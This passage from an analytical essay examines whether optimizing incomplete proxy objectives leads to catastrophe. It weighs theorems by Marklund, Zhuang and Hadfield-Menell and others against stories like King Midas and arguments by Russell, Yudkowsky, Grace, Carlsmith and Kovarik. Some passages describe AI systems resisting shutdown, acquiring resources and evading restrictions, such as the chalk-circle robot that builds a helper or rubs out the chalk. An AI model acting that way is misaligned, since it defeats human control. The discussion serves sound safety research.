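Marklund and colleagues also prove that a weaker agent can do better than the present, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They start from P₀, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and let the agent choose probabilities P over policies to maximize

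λ · (expected proxy value) − KL(P‖P₀).

The KL term penalizes the agent according to how far P is from the starting mixture P₀. The number λ sets the optimization pressure. The sets of policies and outcomes are both finite.

The theorem applies if there is some chance that, in the actual environment, some of the policies in the mixture are better than others. Then, for any positive number of bits, some proxy with at most that much information and some positive λ give an expected true utility above the contemporary value. The proof uses a proxy equal to c times true utility plus independent random noise, where c is small. At λ = 0, the agent follows P₀ and achieves the contemporary value. As λ rises from 0, expected true utility initially grows at a positive rate, equal to c times the average variance in true utility among the policies in the mixture.

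That guarantees an improvement but not a large one. Suppose the mixture contains two policies, one worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, and nobody knows in advance which is which. The variance is then 0.01, so with c = 0.1, each unit of λ adds only about 0.001 at first. The abstract's claim that the right constraint "yields valuable outcomes" is stronger than this guarantee. The theorem also concerns a proxy constructed in the proof, whose errors are unrelated to true utility. Optimizing a proxy with systematic errors could lower true utility from the start.

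The spike example has the same overall shape, with expected true utility rising to 0.95 at moderate power before it collapses. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend limited optimization, and mention quantilizers, which choose at random among the best-scoring actions instead of always taking the best one. To stop in time, a designer still has to know roughly where the peak is, and neither set of theorems locates it. Marklund and his coauthors also see promise in updating the objective while the agent acts. Their information requirement doesn't cover that case, because it applies only to a proxy fixed in advance.

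### Omission and catastrophe

With a threshold, we can ask directly whether omitting an attribute coincides with catastrophe. Suppose the person in the running example, whose utility is U = x + y, regards any utility below 5 as catastrophic. The minimum value of x is 0 throughout.

| proxy | floor of y | omits y? | U at the end | catastrophic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | yes | 4.25 | yes |
| x | 2.9 | yes | 6.55 | no |
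| 19x + y | 0 | no | 4.25 | yes |
| 4x + y | 0 | no | 6.00 | no |

All four combinations occur, so omission is neither necessary nor sufficient for catastrophe.

Utility loss can also be catastrophic without an extreme attribute value. The person with U = x + 20y can reach at most 84.96 and might regard anything below 50 as catastrophic. The proxy 4x + y leaves them at (4, 2), where U is 44 and both attributes are well above their floors.

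## Informal narratives: the premises that stories supply

Most people learn about incomplete objectives from stories rather than theorems. In the stories of King Midas and the broom that won't stop fetching water, a careless wish ends badly. What the wish omits can't explain the ending by itself, because an optimizer can drive an omitted attribute to its minimum and still leave people better off. The ending must also depend on some other premise in the story.

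### Russell's passage

As quoted earlier, Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to an Edge.org discussion, that an optimizer whose objective depends on only k of n variables "will often" push the others to extreme values, and that the result "may" be highly undesirable. He then likened this to the tales of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, in which people get what they literally asked for instead of what they wanted.

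The word "often" is necessary because an optimizer has no reason to change an omitted attribute when the change frees nothing it can use. "May" is also necessary, since the owner of the two bank accounts loses nothing when one of them empties.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* includes two premises that Russell stated just before this passage. The first is that the system's utility function may not match human values, which are hard to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. Gathering resources lets a system change more of the world, and protecting itself makes it hard to stop. The minimisation theorem contains neither idea, and Neth quotes the passage without them.

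Retellings sometimes drop the hedges. AI Impacts keeps one, writing that advanced AI "may not share human values perfectly". In an article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, Russell describes a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind." He is describing a scenario, so a "may" would be out of place, but a reader who sees only that sentence could take it for a general law. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the standard argument for existential risk from AI in order to criticize it. One step in that argument is that an entity with values similar to ours "will generally create a future of virtually no value", a far stronger claim than Russell made in 2014.

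The Future of Life Institute's article also includes a smaller-scale story, about a household robot that finds no meat in the kitchen and cooks the cat. According to the article, the robot doesn't understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. That comparison is a premise about true utility. If the robot had cooked a pumpkin that someone was keeping for decoration, the mechanism would have been the same, but the loss would have been small.

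### Five premises

Neth's version of the informal argument, introduced earlier, is that maximizing the proxy minimizes every unmentioned attribute, that this is bad, and that maximizing the proxy is therefore bad. Only the first premise is a theorem. Someone who wants to conclude that the outcome is catastrophic has to put "catastrophic" in place of "bad" in the second premise as well, and then needs much more to support it. A story has to supply the following:

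- The attribute matters, so true utility falls when the attribute does.
- Its floor lies far below its present value.
- Gains in other attributes do not make up for the loss.
- The optimizer can move the attribute freely.
- Optimization runs to the end, and nobody corrects it on the way.

The running example shows how much the loss depends on each premise. An optimizer that maximizes x starts at (3, 3), where U = x + y = 6. When all five premises roughly hold, the person loses 1.75. Each later row removes one premise and keeps the rest.

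| premise removed | how | change in true utility |
|---|---|---|
| none | floor of y at 0 | −1.75 |
| the attribute matters | U = x | +1.25 |
| distant floor | floor of y at 2.9 | +0.55 |
| no compensation | U = 20x + y | +21.96 |
| free movement | x can be at most 1 above y | +0.47 |
| no correction | someone stops the optimizer at (3.58, 3) | +0.58 |

In this example, removing any one of them turns the loss into a gain.

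The first three premises can be merged into the statement that every feasible state with the attribute at its floor has a true utility below the catastrophe threshold. This is Neth's Actual Balance with a fixed threshold in place of the present state. The other two premises guarantee that the optimizer ends in one of those states. In the running example, the best feasible state without beauty has a true utility of 4.25, so the merged statement is true if the threshold is 5 and false if it is 4.

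### King Midas

In Ovid's version of the story, Midas asks the god Bacchus to let everything he touches turn to gold. He tries the power on a twig, a stone and an apple, and is delighted. His wish made no exception for twigs or bread. He doesn't miss the twig, but the trouble starts at dinner, when his bread turns to gold and he can't eat it.

Food satisfies the first two premises because Midas needs it and its minimum, no food at all, is far below what a king usually eats. Gold can normally compensate for a lack of food, since a king with a full treasury and an empty larder can send out for bread. It fails to compensate Midas only because any bread his servants buy also turns to gold when he touches it. If he could turn the power off, he would still be rich and would only have missed a meal.

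Suppose Midas starts with 10 units of gold (g) and 10 of food (f), where g + f ≤ 20 and neither can fall below 0. Maximizing gold leads to g = 20 and f = 0. If he can trade gold for food one for one, his utility is g + f, which stays at 20. If he can't trade, and his utility is the geometric mean √(gf), it falls from 10 to 0. If his touch couldn't convert one unit of food, he would end with 19 units of gold and 1 of food, and the geometric mean would be about 4.4. The loss can be catastrophic even when utility has a lower bound, because Midas starves without food.

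The last premise does not hold in the original story, so writers who use Midas as an image of irreversible catastrophe have to leave out the ending. Midas begs for release, and Bacchus tells him to wash in the river Pactolus, which removes the power. He survives because he notices the problem at his first bite and because someone can undo the wish.

The golden touch is also less dangerous than an optimizer in one respect, because it affects only what Midas happens to touch. A system that maximized gold would seek out more things to convert, including the granaries, if it could.

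### The sorcerer's apprentice

In Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an apprentice orders a broom to fetch water for a bath and then forgets the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves go on carrying water. The sorcerer comes home and stops them with a command.

This story fits Russell's description less well. The apprentice asked for water, and the harm comes from having too much of it. His true utility rises with the water until the bath is full and then falls, which cannot happen in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because it assumes that more of every attribute is better. The story does fit if we treat the dryness of the house as an omitted attribute. But an order to fill the bath and then stop would have saved the house without mentioning dryness, at least if the broom did no unnecessary work.

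The poem treats correction better, because the apprentice's attempt to stop the process with an axe doubles the flow of water. Even so, the master stops it in a moment, and the only damage is a soaked house.

Neth considers a rule that both tales illustrate: optimize the proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stop. He finds it plausible for public policy and AI, though it assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off. It also requires people to know which way true utility is moving, and he warns that the effects may be delayed or that something other than the optimizer may be causing the decline. Midas notices the harm as soon as his bread turns to gold, but a university department that counts publications might take years to notice that its papers have become worthless.

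### "Value is Fragile"

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, comes closer to the attribute model by imagining minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the events those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends when it has done neither. A third values everything humans do except subjective experience, and it makes real discoveries with no one there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky concludes that there is more than one dimension of value whose loss alone makes the future "null", though he adds that this isn't true of every dimension.

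According to the exchange argument, an optimizer would drive the missing attribute to its floor if cutting the attribute frees resources for its objective. Yudkowsky gives a reason to think this holds for boredom. He says most possible maximizers would explore only as much as is efficient and then keep repeating the best option they had found. Trying new things takes time from that option, so cutting novelty frees time. The answer is less clear for subjective experience. If making discoveries requires consciousness, an optimizer whose objective includes discoveries will keep it, as the firm in an earlier example kept as much rest as its output depended on. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether his third mind is possible.

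The conclusion depends mostly on the premise that other attributes cannot compensate for a missing one. The first mind gets everything right except variety, and the moment it replays is about as good as a moment can be. Someone who values a future by adding up its moments might think this future superb. Judging it worthless requires treating variety as something like a factor in a product, so that no amount of anything else can replace it.

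In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a list of things whose individual loss would eliminate "most of the expected value of the Future". "Most" is a weaker claim than "null". A future with a tenth of the best attainable value could still be worth far more than the present world, if the best is good enough. In that case, actual proxy loss would be negative even though ideal proxy loss would be very large.

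Yudkowsky doesn't defend the premise in *Value is Fragile*. He says the defence relies on three quarters of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias and would take more than a day to summarize, so the essay relies on examples to persuade. The examples provide some evidence, because a reader who recoils from endless repetition has learned something about their own true utility. But that reaction is evidence about removing boredom completely, and it is little evidence about getting boredom slightly wrong.

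He does support the fifth premise, arguing that if nothing in the universe physically embodies human values any longer, "there will be nothing left to want to bring it back". This argument is convincing for a world in which people have already lost control, but it doesn't explain how they lost it.

### What common knowledge can supply

A defender of the stories can reply that every argument leaves out what the audience already knows. A doctor who warns that a drug stops the heart doesn't have to prove that a stopped heart is bad. On this view, the theorem shows the surprising part, that an optimizer will sacrifice what its objective omits, and listeners already know that the loss would be bad.

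This reply works well for human survival. If the omitted attribute is the number of people alive, then it matters, its minimum of 0 is about eight billion below its present value, and hardly anyone thinks that more paperclips would compensate for that loss. The merged premise, that every feasible state with nobody alive is catastrophic, is also much easier to judge than the same premise about beauty, because most people reject a world without people whatever else it contains.

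There are exceptions. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *Value fragility and AI takeover* that people whose ethics focuses on preventing suffering are comparatively content with a universe of paperclips, because paperclips don't suffer. Others might welcome worthy successors to humanity. But a defender can grant both exceptions and still have nearly everyone's agreement.

The fourth and fifth premises, unlike the earlier ones, go beyond common knowledge. They concern what a future optimizer will be able to reach and whether anyone could stop it, which nobody knows in the way that everybody knows people need food.

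Storytellers also choose what to omit, and they choose something vital, like bread, rather than something trivial, like the twig. The stories therefore show that some omissions are disastrous, just as the theorems of Cross and colleagues show that some proxies are, but neither shows how often this happens. Suppose 5 attributes out of 1,000 are indispensable and a proxy omits some at random. If it omits 10, the chance that it misses at least one of the five is about 5 per cent. If it omits 500, the chance is about 97 per cent. Real designers are less likely than chance to omit what is obviously vital, but more likely to omit what they can't measure.

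### Missing parts and small errors

Grace mainly objects that "Value is Fragile" concerns the wrong kind of mistake. Its examples show that value "is not resilient to having components of it moved to zero", which she considers a weird meaning for "fragile". An AI system trained on many examples of what people want would make smaller errors. She compares values to faces. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, which ruins the face, but image generators almost never do. She guesses that writing human values down from memory seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion after the methods changed.

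The exponential example from the discussion of concavity, where true utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y) and the best state is (0, 0), supports her. A proxy that omits y reduces the person's utility by about 22,024 units, while one that includes both terms but overweights the first by 1 per cent reduces it by about 0.000025.

A "small" error is hard to define, however. In the same example, the proxy 1.01x + y also overweights x by 1 per cent, and it leads to the same disaster as leaving y out, because any loss of y can be offset by enough x. Whether an error is harmless depends on its effect at the states an optimizer can reach, not on its percentage size.

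Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that a proxy within ε of true utility at every state is nearly harmless, but they worry more about proxies that are almost perfect in simple cases, which people can easily understand and check, and wrong elsewhere. The comparison with faces has a similar weakness. An image generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer searches for the highest-scoring image, which may be a rare one whose score is wrong.

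Grace has a further argument that doesn't depend on the size of training errors. People's values differ, probably even after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range of values. A future controlled by an AI system with values in that range would be no worse in expectation than one controlled by other people. Alignment therefore doesn't need to be perfect, though Grace says nobody knows how close is close enough. She also can't describe a slight difference in utility functions that would be disastrous, and asks whether a slightly different concept of justice is supposed to be one.

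Carlsmith defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future optimized intensely for one of them will be of little value to the other. In one of his counterexamples, an agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied by a future optimized for an agent that wants as many as possible. In another, an agent that cares a little about how things go for someone else may leave them with plenty, if their wants are modest. He also says he would not be surprised to find the best future according to various other people pretty great.

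He thinks people's intuitions about fragility come largely from Yudkowsky's examples and from abstract arguments such as Russell's passage about n variables. In his view, neither is enough to show when fragility applies.

Carlsmith also lists the unstated assumptions in the image of a paperclip maximizer. The agent values each extra unit of resources as much as the last, cares about the whole future without limit, and has only one goal, which is very different from what people want. If an AI system instead had a slightly distorted idea of being helpful, harmless and honest, it is much less clear how hard it would have to optimize before the results diverged from what people want. Similar values tend to stay correlated under mild optimization, and he thinks some extremity is needed to break the correlation.

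Even then, the argument he knows best implies only that the world the optimizer ranks highest is no better for other people, on average, than a random one. This is less specific than the claim that an attribute falls to its minimum. It matches the heavy-tailed models, in which true utility returns to a baseline, and whether the outcome is catastrophic again depends on how bad that baseline is.

Grace also doubts that AI systems would optimize as far as possible. An agent that cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game accumulating resources. A system built from many fixed responses might tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. She expects the market to favour systems of roughly this kind if full maximizers are as hard to use safely as they are in the stories.

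The disagreement has continued. In an essay on how human-like a safe AI's motivations need to be, Carlsmith criticizes a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The extinction argument with its premises written out

Kovarik and colleagues examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" because it doesn't predict that anyone will optimize to that extreme.

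Without endorsing the hypothesis, they write out an argument for it that justifies each step and states most of the premises the stories leave unspoken. First, attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to express in terms of physics. A misspecified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt the environment, because almost anything can serve as a resource. Extreme disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and surroundings. Finally, restrictions on a powerful agent will fail by default, because there are so many ways around them.

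They illustrate the last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could build a second robot, to which the order doesn't apply, talk someone into acting for it, or rub out the chalk.

For each step, they ask what a formal model would need in order to test it. The earlier discussion of monotonicity covered the requirement that the things people care about must not be basic ingredients of the environment. The other steps add three more:

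- An agent must be able to modify or dismantle nearly any part of the environment. Software for virtual conferences fails, because its furniture is inert.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. A racing game in which a boat can crash doesn't qualify.
- There must be some way round restrictions. The environment could contain other agents that react flexibly, let the agent copy itself, place every constraint on the agent inside the environment, or behave in ways its designer didn't foresee.

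Kovarik and colleagues don't apply this test to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but the results are fairly clear. The optimizer can lower any attribute, which roughly satisfies the condition about dismantling. One could represent extinction by making the number of living people an attribute with a minimum of 0, but that would make human life a basic ingredient of the environment, which the first requirement forbids.

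The optimizer in the model also can't get around restrictions. There is only one optimizer, it can't copy itself, and the floors and the cost limit are fixed from outside. If the designers set a minimum level of beauty, the optimizer respects it forever. This makes the designers' task easier than it is in the extinction argument, but the optimizer can also adjust each valued thing directly, one at a time, which makes their task harder. Because these distortions have opposite effects, the model isn't simply too pessimistic or too optimistic about extinction.

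Simple models fail because each condition makes an environment more complicated, and so harder to prove anything about. The real world meets all the conditions but is far too complicated for rigorous proofs. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI, if the danger is real, might be "invisible" to current scientific methods, since studying it empirically instead could involve building the systems in question. They leave open the possibility of splitting the problem into parts that manageable models could handle separately. The minimisation theorem could handle one such part, since it shows why, in a world where everything uses up the same budget, an optimizer would take what its objective leaves out.
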